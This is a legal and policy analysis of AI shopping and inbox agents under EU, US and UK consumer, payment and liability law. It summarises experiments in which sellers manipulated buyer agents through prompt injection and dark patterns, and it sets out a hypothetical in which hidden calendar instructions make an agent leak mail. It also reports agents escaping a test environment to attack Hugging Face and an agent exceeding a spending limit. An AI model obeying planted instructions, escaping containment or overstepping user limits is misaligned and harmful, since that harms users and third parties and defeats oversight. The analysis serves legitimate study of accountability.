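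That is true of the rules on layout and prominence, but probably too strong for Article 8(2) as a whole. The button rule applies only if placing the order involves a button or a similar function. The duty to obtain an explicit acknowledgement applies either way, and its wording does not require a screen. A shop's API could refuse any order that lacks a statement that the user accepts an obligation to pay a stated total. The agent's provider could get that statement from the user in its own app. The shop still could not check by itself that a human ever saw the statement.

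The shop also has no direct way to make the provider cooperate. The law firm CMS's *AI shopping agents* explains that the equivalent British rules bind the retailer that enters into the contract, not the provider. The provider may commit an unfair commercial practice if it designs its service so that retailers cannot comply. In the EU too, the duties in the Consumer Rights Directive fall on the trader who sells. The provider therefore controls what the user sees but has few of the disclosure duties, unless it also sells the goods.

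### Compliance by protocol

Busch's main remedy is "compliance by protocol". Firms would build information duties, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents and shops use to deal with each other, so that the software enforces most of the rules.

A shopper could approve a digital instruction to buy one laptop by Friday for no more than €500, including delivery. The shop's system would send the price, the product's characteristics and the withdrawal terms in fixed fields. The protocol would compare the total with the limit and reject an order for €620 before anyone pays. If the total is within the limit, the order would carry a copy of the instruction, which could later prove what the shopper agreed to. The same channel could carry a withdrawal notice back to the shop.

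Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses cryptographically signed "mandates". One type records in advance what the user allows an agent to buy when the user will not be present. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The protocol addresses this problem.

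One objection is that a protocol can verify an instruction but not the quality of the consent behind it. If the user approves "a good laptop, up to €2,000" because the app suggested that figure, every check will pass and the user may still overpay. The user consents when setting up the agent instead of when the order is placed, so a company trying to manipulate people would do it on the setup screen. Busch's proposal would then need ordinary rules on screen design for the provider's app, at least during setup.

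Large technology and payment companies that also want to sell agents will probably write the protocols, and small shops would have to accept whatever they design. A similar concern could be raised about CERRE, because the series that includes the paper received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Busch's title pages state that these members bear no responsibility for its contents. The proposal should still be judged on its merits, but these interests are a reason for public authorities, and not only companies, to approve the consent fields.

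Busch accepts that early regulation could misjudge a technology that is still changing, but he thinks acting too late is now the greater danger. He compares the situation with the EU's platform laws, which arrived after a few companies had consolidated their position. Others might reply that new rules are premature because consumers can usually return purchases they dislike. Some estimates put agents' share of online sales at 10% to 20% by 2030. If they are roughly right, there is a strong case for settling the contract question soon, because shops need to know whether their sales are valid. The case for detailed technical rules is weaker, and Busch wants lighter rules for agents whose users confirm every step than for agents that buy alone.

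### How agents choose, and how sellers influence them

The right of withdrawal helps users who notice a bad purchase, but experiments on shopping agents suggest that many bad purchases would be hard to notice, because the agent picks a tolerable product for a poor reason.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had language models shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the position, price, ratings and labels of the products. The models tended to concentrate their purchases on a few products and ignore others entirely. They also favoured certain positions on the page, though these differed between models, and an update to a model could change which products sold. They were less likely to choose products tagged "sponsored" and more likely to choose those the platform endorsed. A seller's AI could win a significantly larger share of purchases by making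 small changes to a product description.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. Every model tested strongly tended to accept the first reasonable offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. The researchers also had sellers try to manipulate the buyers, sometimes with prompt injection, which is text containing hidden instructions for the model. Some models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the manipulative seller, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

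The most direct test of the law's assumption concerns dark patterns, page designs such as a pre-ticked insurance box that trick people into choices they did not intend. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks containing such designs. The designs steered agents to the outcome the designer wanted in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for human participants. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible.

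All three studies date from 2025, and current models may do better, although *DECEPTICON* found that greater capability made the problem worse. The simulated markets also left out things that protect real buyers, such as a shop's concern for its reputation.

Even if the numbers have improved, these experiments show a weakness in how the law protects people. A pre-ticked box that fools a person is an unfair practice, but hidden text that fools only an agent may not be, because no person read it. Busch similarly argues, in discussing prompt injection, that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but offers no equivalent protection for the agents acting for them. He adds that a merchant running an agent has an incentive to make it steer buyers to the merchant's own products, and that the agent's user may not be able to tell.

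### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission had a chance to address this in its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026. Busch (2025), *Consumer Law for AI Agents*, had already examined how consumer law would work with agents. According to Tamim (2025), *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, Busch wanted the act to cover agents explicitly so that it would not assume a human buyer.

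The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific duties. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the main ones. Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or running online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation. Other articles cover influencer marketing, advertising and pricing based on profiles, and virtual currencies in games. Breaking any of the new duties would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Recital 5, the proposal replaces the directive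 with a regulation because the Commission wants to enforce some of the rules itself.

As the blog describes them, Articles 10 to 13 regulate what traders do to consumers and contain no separate rule for software that buys on a consumer's behalf. Whether they protect the agent's user depends on how courts read Article 10. Its first part, on deceiving or manipulating consumers, does not easily fit hidden text aimed at an agent. Its second part, on materially distorting consumers' economic behaviour, fits better. A shop that tricks an agent into adding a warranty changes what the consumer buys, which is arguably such a distortion even though nobody deceived the consumer directly.

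It is also uncertain whether an API would count as an online interface. The Digital Services Act, from which Article 10 borrows its wording, defines the term as any software, including websites and apps. If the new act uses that definition, an API has a good chance of qualifying.

Article 10 would be easier to apply to the agent's provider. A company that offers a shopping agent to consumers is a trader with an online interface, so it would not be allowed to design the setup screen to push people towards high spending limits. That would address much of the objection about the quality of consent under a protocol.

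The proposed Digital Fairness Act does not cover who can acknowledge an obligation to pay, because that rule is in the Consumer Rights Directive. The Commission proposed a companion directive on the same day that would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, so Parliament and the member states could settle the question there. Neither proposal is law yet, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so the existing rules will govern agents' purchases for some time.

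### American contract law expects machines to buy

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that a person uses to initiate an action or respond to messages without an individual's review. Under Section 14, electronic agents can form contracts with humans or with each other, and two agents can do so even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent took part in making it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

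The drafters mostly had simple programs in mind, such as a system that reorders stock when it runs low. But in their official comments they acknowledged that artificial intelligence might one day let electronic agents act autonomously, not just automatically, and suggested that courts could read the definition to include such agents. The American answer to Busch's question of whether agents' contracts are valid is therefore a fairly clear yes.

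That clarity helps shops more than consumers. Section 10 of UETA lets individuals escape a contract that resulted from their own error only if they made the error while dealing with another person's electronic agent and that agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. After discovering the error, they must also promptly notify the other side, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have used it or benefited from it.

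This rule was written for someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website that has no confirmation page. If a shopping agent misreads its user's limit, the error is made by the user's software, which was dealing with the shop's system while the user was elsewhere. A lawyer could argue that an agent's errors should count as the individual's, since its actions do. That is a fair reading of the two sections together, but it stretches the words "made by the individual", and the argument would fail anyway if the shop had an ordinary "review your order" page.

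The ordinary law of mistake applies where section 10(2) does not. A buyer can sometimes escape a contract because of a one-sided mistake, most obviously if the seller knew or had reason to know of it. An online shop does not usually know what limit a customer gave their software. It might know if the order carried a signed instruction, so a protocol like Google's could give American buyers a defence they now lack.

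The federal Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act adds a safeguard for subscriptions that assumes a human buyer. It requires sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly and obtain the consumer's "express informed consent" before charging them. A seller that signed up the inbox manager without reaching its user would have trouble showing that the user was informed. No such rule applies to a single purchase like the laptop.

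### Does giving an agent your login authorise its transfers?

A different body of law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, decides who bears the loss when money leaves a consumer's bank account by debit card or electronic transfer. If a transfer was unauthorised, the consumer is liable for at most $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the loss, and normally for at most $500 if they report it later. They can be liable for more only if they fail to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, and then only for transfers made after that deadline.

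The outcome therefore depends on the meaning of "unauthorised". Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the regulation's official interpretation, for example, a consumer who gives access to a family member or co-worker is fully liable for transfers beyond what they allowed until they notify the bank.

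A bank would argue that an agent is in the same position as the co-worker. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, similarly suggests that the general limit on consumers' liability may not apply when agents are involved, because the consumer has handed over a card or credentials. Lande (2026), writing for the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that agents could instead dramatically increase banks' liability under the same regulation. Both could be right, because liability depends on what goes wrong.

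| What happened | Probable status under Regulation E | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays more than its user allowed | Authorised | The user gave it access and receives the goods |
| The agent buys something its user never wanted | Probably authorised until the user notifies the bank | The co-worker example |
| A malicious web page tricks the agent into paying a thief | Disputed | The thief had no authority, but the payment came from an agent that did |
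| A thief steals the login from the agent's provider | Probably unauthorised | The user never gave the thief access |

Arguing that the agent, unlike the co-worker, is not a person may not help consumers much. The argument has support in Regulation E, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation. But if the agent is only a tool, the consumer initiated the transfer by using it, so the transfer cannot be unauthorised. The Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's assistant as a tool in a dispute about access to Amazon, which spared users from being treated as hackers' accomplices. In payment law, the same description would make users liable for the transfer. Alternatively, a court could treat the agent's provider as the person who received the login, and the co-worker example would apply again.

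The consumer has a better argument based on the reason for the rule. It is sensible to make people answer for a co-worker they chose to trust, because the bank cannot know what instructions the co-worker had. An agent's instructions, however, can be sent to the bank with the payment. If a bank receives a signed limit of $500 and still pays $620, the usual justification no longer applies. But neither the regulation nor its interpretation makes an exception for this, and no court seems to have considered one.

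Credit cards come under a different statute, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits liability for unauthorised use to $50. Its definition of unauthorised use also requires that the cardholder received no benefit and that the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A buyer who has received the laptop their agent ordered will usually fail both tests. Credit cards do give better protection in other situations, such as when the goods never arrive.

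### A laptop for 620 when the limit was 500

Suppose the shopping agent's user sets a lower limit this time, 500 including delivery. The agent finds a laptop at 620, decides that its better screen justifies the price, and orders it. The laptop arrives and matches its description. One user lives in Lisbon and pays in euros, and the other lives in Ohio and pays in dollars.

The user's loss is not entirely obvious, because they now own a laptop that may well be worth 620. They have lost the 120 they did not want to spend, and if they cannot return the laptop, they have also lost the choice of keeping the whole 620.

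| Step | Lisbon | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper orders at 620 | The contract probably binds the user if the shopper pressed a correctly labelled button, and it may not if the order went through an API without an acknowledgement (Consumer Rights Directive, Article 8(2)) | The contract probably binds the user (UETA, section 14), and the right to undo errors does not fit (section 10) |
| The payment goes through | The bank would normally ask the user to approve €620 | No general rule requires the user's approval, and the payment counts as authorised (Regulation E for a debit card, Truth in Lending Act for a credit card) |
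| The user sees the receipt | 14 days from delivery to withdraw for a full refund (Articles 9 and 13) | A refund only if the shop's own policy allows it |
| Who bears the loss | The shop takes the laptop back, and the user normally pays the return postage | The user |

In Lisbon, the payment step could stop the purchase. EU payment rules require banks to confirm a customer's identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and for online payments to link the confirmation to the exact amount and recipient. A payment provider can skip this for payments it considers low-risk, but only up to €500, so a €620 payment would normally produce a message on the user's phone showing the amount and the shop's name. If the user ignores it, the payment fails. If the user approves it without looking, the payment is authorised and the bank owes nothing, but the user still has the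 right to withdraw from the purchase.

European payment law generally requires a person to approve expensive purchases, even where contract law might have left them to the agent. There are exceptions, for example where the user has put the shop on a list of trusted recipients. A purchase that needs this approval is no longer fully delegated. Companies that sell agents may see that as an obstacle, and it would be one for someone buying forty office chairs. For a consumer with a limit of €500, the approval request comes at almost exactly the right moment.

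The user in Ohio has no statutory right to change their mind about an ordinary online purchase. The Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule covers sales at people's homes and at temporary locations, not websites. If the shop accepts returns, as many American shops do within a few weeks, the result is much the same as in Lisbon. If the laptop was a final sale, the user keeps it and pays $620. Their remaining claim is against the agent's provider, whose software did not follow a clear instruction.

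Users in both the EU and the US can prevent an agent from overspending by setting the limit on the payment method. A virtual card with a limit of 500 will decline a charge of 620, whatever the agent decides, while a limit typed into a chat window works only if the model follows it. It would be reasonable to expect providers of shopping agents to offer such a card by default, but neither the Consumer Rights Directive nor Regulation E requires it.

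### Bank terms and California's scrutiny

American banks have begun limiting what agents can do before courts decide what Regulation E means for them. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Citi still lets some outside services read account information but not move money. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

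In November several banks also changed their terms. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) describes Citi's new clause. If a customer gives an agent their login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, even if the agent misunderstood or exceeded its instructions. Citi accepts no duty to check whether the agent's actions match what the customer asked for. The clause also covers what other people do with the login if it leaks. PNC and Citizens followed with similar positions, and Wells Fargo's terms, effective from 24 November, count transactions by a customer's AI agent as authorised even if the customer did not intend them.

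Much of this restates the co-worker example, but the part about leaked logins goes further. Someone who steals a password from an agent's provider has no authority from the customer, and the customer gains nothing from the theft, so the transfer looks unauthorised under Regulation E. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also voids any agreement in which consumers waive their rights under the Act. A bank cannot avoid this rule by defining a thief's transfers as the customer's own, because the rule would then mean very little. Citi's clause makes an exception where the applicable law provides otherwise, which may be how the bank would defend it. The clause might then be valid but have no effect when a login is stolen, the situation that worries customers most.

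In September a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*). The banks have a reasonable case for caution, because they cannot see how an outside agent works, and a customer who shares a password with one creates a risk the bank did not choose.

Banks also stand to lose money if agents move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay interest. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, according to which JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn nothing. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Citi's terms let customers use the bank's own AI agents without the extra liability. That is consistent with a security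 concern, because Citi can supervise its own software, but it also gives customers a reason to avoid competitors' agents.

California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December. A day earlier, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) had described regulators' interest in the same issue. The state has not established that any bank broke the law.

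If California decides to act, an obvious tool is its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In a 2013 case against Bank of America, the state's Supreme Court held that a breach of a federal banking statute can count as an unlawful practice under the state law. California could argue that the leaked-login clause is an unlawful waiver under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It would have a harder time challenging the clause on agents that exceed their instructions, because the banks can point to the official interpretation of Regulation E. The largest banks hold national charters, so they would also argue that federal law limits how far a state can regulate them.

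Courts may not address these questions for years, although lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' transactions to lead to litigation. Until then, the clauses can influence customers even if partly void. If a thief empties a customer's account, the customer may read that they authorised the transfers and never file a dispute, or hesitate while Regulation E's deadlines keep running.

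## Who answers for what an agent does

The banks' new contract clauses determine who bears a loss, but they bind only the people who accepted them. Agents can also harm other people, and several companies usually contribute to what an agent does.

### Four contributors to one leaked letter

Suppose a start-up sells the inbox manager and runs it on a larger company's language model, while a third company supplies the tool that connects it to the user's calendar. A stranger sends the user an invitation containing hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to forward recent mail to everyone in the address book. The calendar tool passes the instructions on unfiltered, the model follows them, and the start-up's program lets the agent forward the mail, including the friend's letter about a bad month, to forty people without asking. The user had switched off confirmation requests a month earlier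 because they were a nuisance.

The stranger is most to blame, but the friend will probably never find out who the stranger was. Everyone else in the chain controlled something that could have stopped the leak.

| Contributor | What it controls | Duties under state chatbot laws | Duties under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How the model reacts to hidden instructions | Usually none, unless it also offers the app | Documentation, and risk tests for the most capable models |
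| App company | Which tools the agent has and when it must ask | All of them, if the app counts as a chatbot | Disclosure, as the provider |
| Tool supplier | What the tool accepts and returns | None | A written agreement with the provider, but only for high-risk systems |
| User | The instruction, the access and the settings | None | None, if the use is personal |

In the United States, the friend would have to rely mostly on general law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects courts to draw on agency law, the rules about one party acting for another. Courts are unlikely to treat the software as a legal actor, and would instead ask whether the person or company that deployed it had authorised what it did.

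Software suppliers could be liable alongside their customers. A court let discrimination claims go ahead against Workday, which makes recruitment software, on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. But federal employment law expressly covers an employer's agents, so the reasoning may not extend to claims outside that law, such as one over a leaked letter.

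The friend could also sue for negligence. No developer has made a language model fully resistant to hidden instructions, so the model maker could argue that it warned its customers about the weakness. The start-up would find it harder to explain why forty emails needed no approval, since a limit on bulk mail is obvious and easy to add. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct considered reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards become firmer.

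A model maker's contract may require the start-up to cover such losses, but Frankfurt Kurnit points out that these contracts do not bind consumers or regulators, so the friend could still sue either company.

In California, AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The start-up may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the tool supplier was at fault. The law therefore denies all four contributors the autonomy defence, but it does not determine how they share the blame.

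There is a good case for holding the app company responsible first, because it chooses the model and the tools and decides when the agent must ask for permission. The main objection is that the app company may be a start-up with no money, while the model maker is rich and knows far more about the model's weaknesses. Victims would be better off if they could claim the whole loss from any company at fault and leave the companies to divide the cost later.

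### Where the single operator stops

California's SB 243 defines the operator as whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. This definition works well when one company runs the character and displays its words, as in the lawsuits that led to the law, but less well when a connected service causes the harm.

Suppose the companion app orders gifts through a shop that has its own AI assistant. After an order, the shop's assistant starts texting the sixteen-year-old user every evening, asking whether they feel lonely and recommending another present. The app's operator did not write these messages and may not know about them. The shop would argue that its assistant only provides customer service, which California's SB 243 excludes. A court might decide that asking a teenager about loneliness goes beyond customer service and makes the shop an operator too. Until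 a court rules that way, neither company clearly owes the teenager SB 243's protections, even though the shop got the teenager's phone number through the app.

If the shop's messages appeared inside the companion app instead, the operator would probably be responsible, because the user would be reading them in a conversation with the operator's chatbot and the operator could filter them. Legal responsibility would then depend on whether the message came through a chat window or by text, which makes little difference to the teenager.

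A third arrangement lets users connect outside tools that the operator has never reviewed. The operator did not choose these tools, but it chose to accept any tool, and it could exclude minors' accounts from the feature.

Model makers pose a different problem because they can change a chatbot's behaviour without being its operator. Connecticut's exclusion for companies that only supply a model makes sense for age checks, since those companies don't know who the users are. But a model update could suddenly weaken a crisis protocol, putting the operator in breach because of a change it didn't make. State laws could address both problems by making the operator responsible for everything that reaches a user through connections it offers, and by requiring suppliers to give notice of changes that affect safety.

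### British regulators apply the law they have

The UK has no equivalent of California's companion chatbot law, and its regulators have mostly applied general law to agents. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The law firm RPC's commentary, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

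Comparing agents with employees settles many questions of responsibility when the agent works for the business. A shop whose refund agent wrongly rejects a claim can't blame the software company. Most of the CMA's examples involve such agents, which handle refunds, marketing or customer queries. In the example closest to an agent working for the shopper, a service that uses an agent to find customers the cheapest deal must disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers.

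On 30 October 2026 the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) issued a joint statement on agents that work for consumers, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). According to the forum's page for the statement, it explains how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what it expects of firms bringing such agents to market.

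The forum had sounded more worried in April. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarised a blog post in which the forum said agents were outpacing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control. The two positions are compatible, because a law can cover a product before regulators are able to supervise it. But blurred liability is a problem with the rules as well as with supervision, and applying existing law to agents does not by itself make clear which of four contributors broke it.

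The approach had its first prominent test on 24 November, when Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said suppliers must tell people about an agent's risks and limits, explain what different levels of access and autonomy mean, and make the agent easy to control. It also said the terms must match the marketing and must not surprise people about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after several weeks of talks with the CMA, which did not publish the changes and was still in discussions with the company.

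The ban on surprises could matter a great deal. A supplier that advertises an agent as safe to leave alone with a shopping list would struggle to rely on a clause that makes the customer pay for every mistake. The rule would be much harder to use against a supplier that was open about the risk from the start.

Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could also come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, help make payments or make investment decisions for consumers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would then supervise those companies under rules much more detailed than general consumer law.

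### The FTC chair's tool argument

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, had long opposed using that power against AI companies without evidence of harm. In 2024 he dissented when the agency penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the FTC cancelled the order a year later.

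In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that autonomous agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. A follow-up by the safety evaluator METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

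Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson, speaking at a Reuters event on 25 September, saw no need for new laws yet and wanted to find out first whether consumer protection and product liability law were enough. Ferguson also criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as a way to avoid liability. He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

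This argument works well against a company that gives its own agents a task, as OpenAI did. It is less helpful with consumer agents, because the user tells the tool what to do. Taken literally, it would make Maria responsible for whatever her correspondent says to a garage. It is also little help when an agent does something nobody told it to do, such as forwarding the friend's letter.

Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" may be more useful. A log can show whether the user asked for an action, whether hidden text triggered it, and which limits the company had set. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the remark creates a de facto federal standard for detailed logs. That probably reads too much into one comment at a conference, but a company without logs would have trouble defending itself in an FTC investigation.

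Days later, press reports said the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly covers safety controls for agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. It could show how far the FTC can go under existing law, although those incidents involved companies' own tests rather than products consumers were using.

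### Laws that require intent

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead or harm anyone. Laws that depend on what a person intended are difficult to apply to agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in the week after Ferguson's speech that hacking laws are poorly suited to holding people liable for what agents do. Ohm agrees that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute Amazon used against Perplexity, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

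Suppose the user asks the inbox manager to find an old hotel booking. The agent comes across a relative's password in a family email, logs in to the relative's travel account and finds the booking there. A human assistant who did this would have intended the access. With an agent, the user wanted only a booking number and the start-up never considered that the agent might do this, so perhaps nobody intended the access.

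This gap is narrower for companies that know what their agents do. If a start-up has fifty reports of its agent using other people's passwords and keeps selling it unchanged, a prosecutor could argue that the company intends the result because it knows the result will follow. A user who tells an agent to "get in however you can" couldn't convincingly claim to be surprised either.

Congress could close more of the gap by making companies civilly liable when they recklessly or carelessly release agents that break into other people's systems, while still requiring intent for criminal charges and for claims against users. This would meet most of the objection that, because hacking is a crime, people could go to prison for a software error they did not foresee. The judges in the Amazon case had a similar concern about ordinary people who use AI browsers.

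Most of the chatbot protections apply regardless of intent, so an operator that fails to send a crisis referral or a disclosure notice has broken the rule. The need to prove intent mainly weakens laws that protect strangers, such as hacking statutes and California's 2019 bot law, and strangers have few other protections.

### Private users and the strangers their agents contact

Like Utah's and Maine's disclosure rules, consumer law regulates businesses that deal with consumers, so it does not fit a call from Maria's correspondent to a garage. The CMA's comparison with employees does not apply to her, and the AI Act's exclusion of personal use exempts her from a deployer's duties.

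If the correspondent invents a cheaper offer from a rival and the garage lowers its price, the garage may be able to cancel the deal under contract law for material misrepresentation. In most American states it would not have to prove that anyone lied deliberately. But once the garage has finished the repair there is little left to cancel, and few garages would go to court over $80.

Strangers are worse off where there is no deal. A person who gets thirty calls from an agent chasing a refund, or about whom an agent has published something false, has to sue for harassment or defamation. These claims usually require proof of at least carelessness, and it may be hard to show that a user was careless in asking for a refund. The stranger also has to find the user, which Scott Shambaugh could not do at first when the agent published its attack on him.

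It seems fair to hold the user responsible for what they told the agent to do and the company for what the agent added. Someone who tells an agent to ring a landlord every ten minutes should answer for those calls. If the user asked for one polite inquiry and the agent made thirty calls, the company should answer for them because it designed the system. Dividing responsibility this way requires a log of instructions and actions, and a way for the person contacted to obtain it.

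The division of responsibility no longer works when people use free software to run agents on their own computers. There may be no seller, so the user is the only realistic defendant.

### Product liability for software

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the new version covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless. Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

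A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the product can learn or gain new features after its release, and how other products connected to it could foreseeably affect it. The manufacturer stays responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control. These rules fit agents well, since an agent's behaviour depends heavily on what it is connected to and changes with each new model.

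The directive also handles harm with several contributors better than chatbot laws do. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker is liable too, and a component can be software or a connected digital service. The start-up, the model maker and the calendar company could therefore all be liable, and the victim could claim the full amount from any of them. The start-up could not reduce what it owes by blaming the stranger who planted the hidden text, but a court could reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault.

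Victims can now win a case without understanding the software. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The types of damage that count are much narrower:

| Harm | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
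| The companion contributes to a medically recognised depression | Yes, whether in the user or the user's sister |
| The inbox manager permanently deletes a family's letters and photos | Yes, if the loss costs money and the data had no professional use |
| The inbox manager leaks the friend's letter | No, unless it causes a medically recognised illness |
| The shopper spends €620 instead of €500 | No, because the loss is only financial |

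EU data protection law gives the friend a better claim over the leaked letter. Anyone harmed by a breach of its rules can seek compensation from the company responsible, including for distress. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI systems where someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

American product liability varies by state, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in the Garcia case allowed claims about the Character.AI app's design to proceed. Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to allege that agents had defective designs, too few safeguards or inadequate warnings, and Florida's attorney general has already made such arguments against OpenAI. American courts generally don't allow product claims for purely financial losses either, so product liability doesn't cover the shopper's overspending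 on either side of the Atlantic.

### A duty to act in the user's interest

The AI AGENT Act, sponsored by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is one of the first serious federal proposals for consumer agents. Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the same day OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as pending in the Senate's commerce committee.

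The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026) has two aims, competition and loyalty. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million U.S. customers or subscribers to let users appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post or manage accounts for them. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* compares the required interface to a service door open to any agent. The draft covers personal finance services, so it could require the largest banks to restore the account access they recently denied to outside agents. Platforms could still set security standards and deny access to agents that fail them.

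In exchange for access, the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC by attesting to its own compliance. The FTC or an independent certification body would have 180 days to evaluate each registration. The FTC would set up a procedure for removing providers that break the rules.

The duties in the June draft are easier to assess one by one. The agent could not:

- manage the user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes the user foreseeable harm, or conflicts with the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
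- use the user's data for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale;
- pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's specific permission.

It would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user can see. No contract or consent could waive these duties. Biometric Update calls the duties of loyalty, care and data restraint the proposal's most consequential provisions. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary of the bill from Sen. Mark Warner's office, justifies the duties on the grounds that an agent with access to email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, must put a client's interests before their own.

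Critics mostly object to what the bill leaves out. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent makes an unauthorised purchase. It also does not address agents that operate the user's own browser, like Perplexity's. The firm expects disputes over when persuading an agent becomes interfering with it, since sellers will have even more reason to target agents.

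The draft prohibits benefits to "the custodial user agent", which is software, although the company earns the commission. A court would probably read the phrase to include the company, but legislators could easily name it explicitly. A person who runs an agent only for themselves counts as a provider and would have to register with the FTC before their own software could use the interface. Providers must maintain reasonable measures to prevent breaches by their agents, but they are accountable for breaches only where there is a "pattern or practice" of them, so one badly treated user might get nothing from the FTC.

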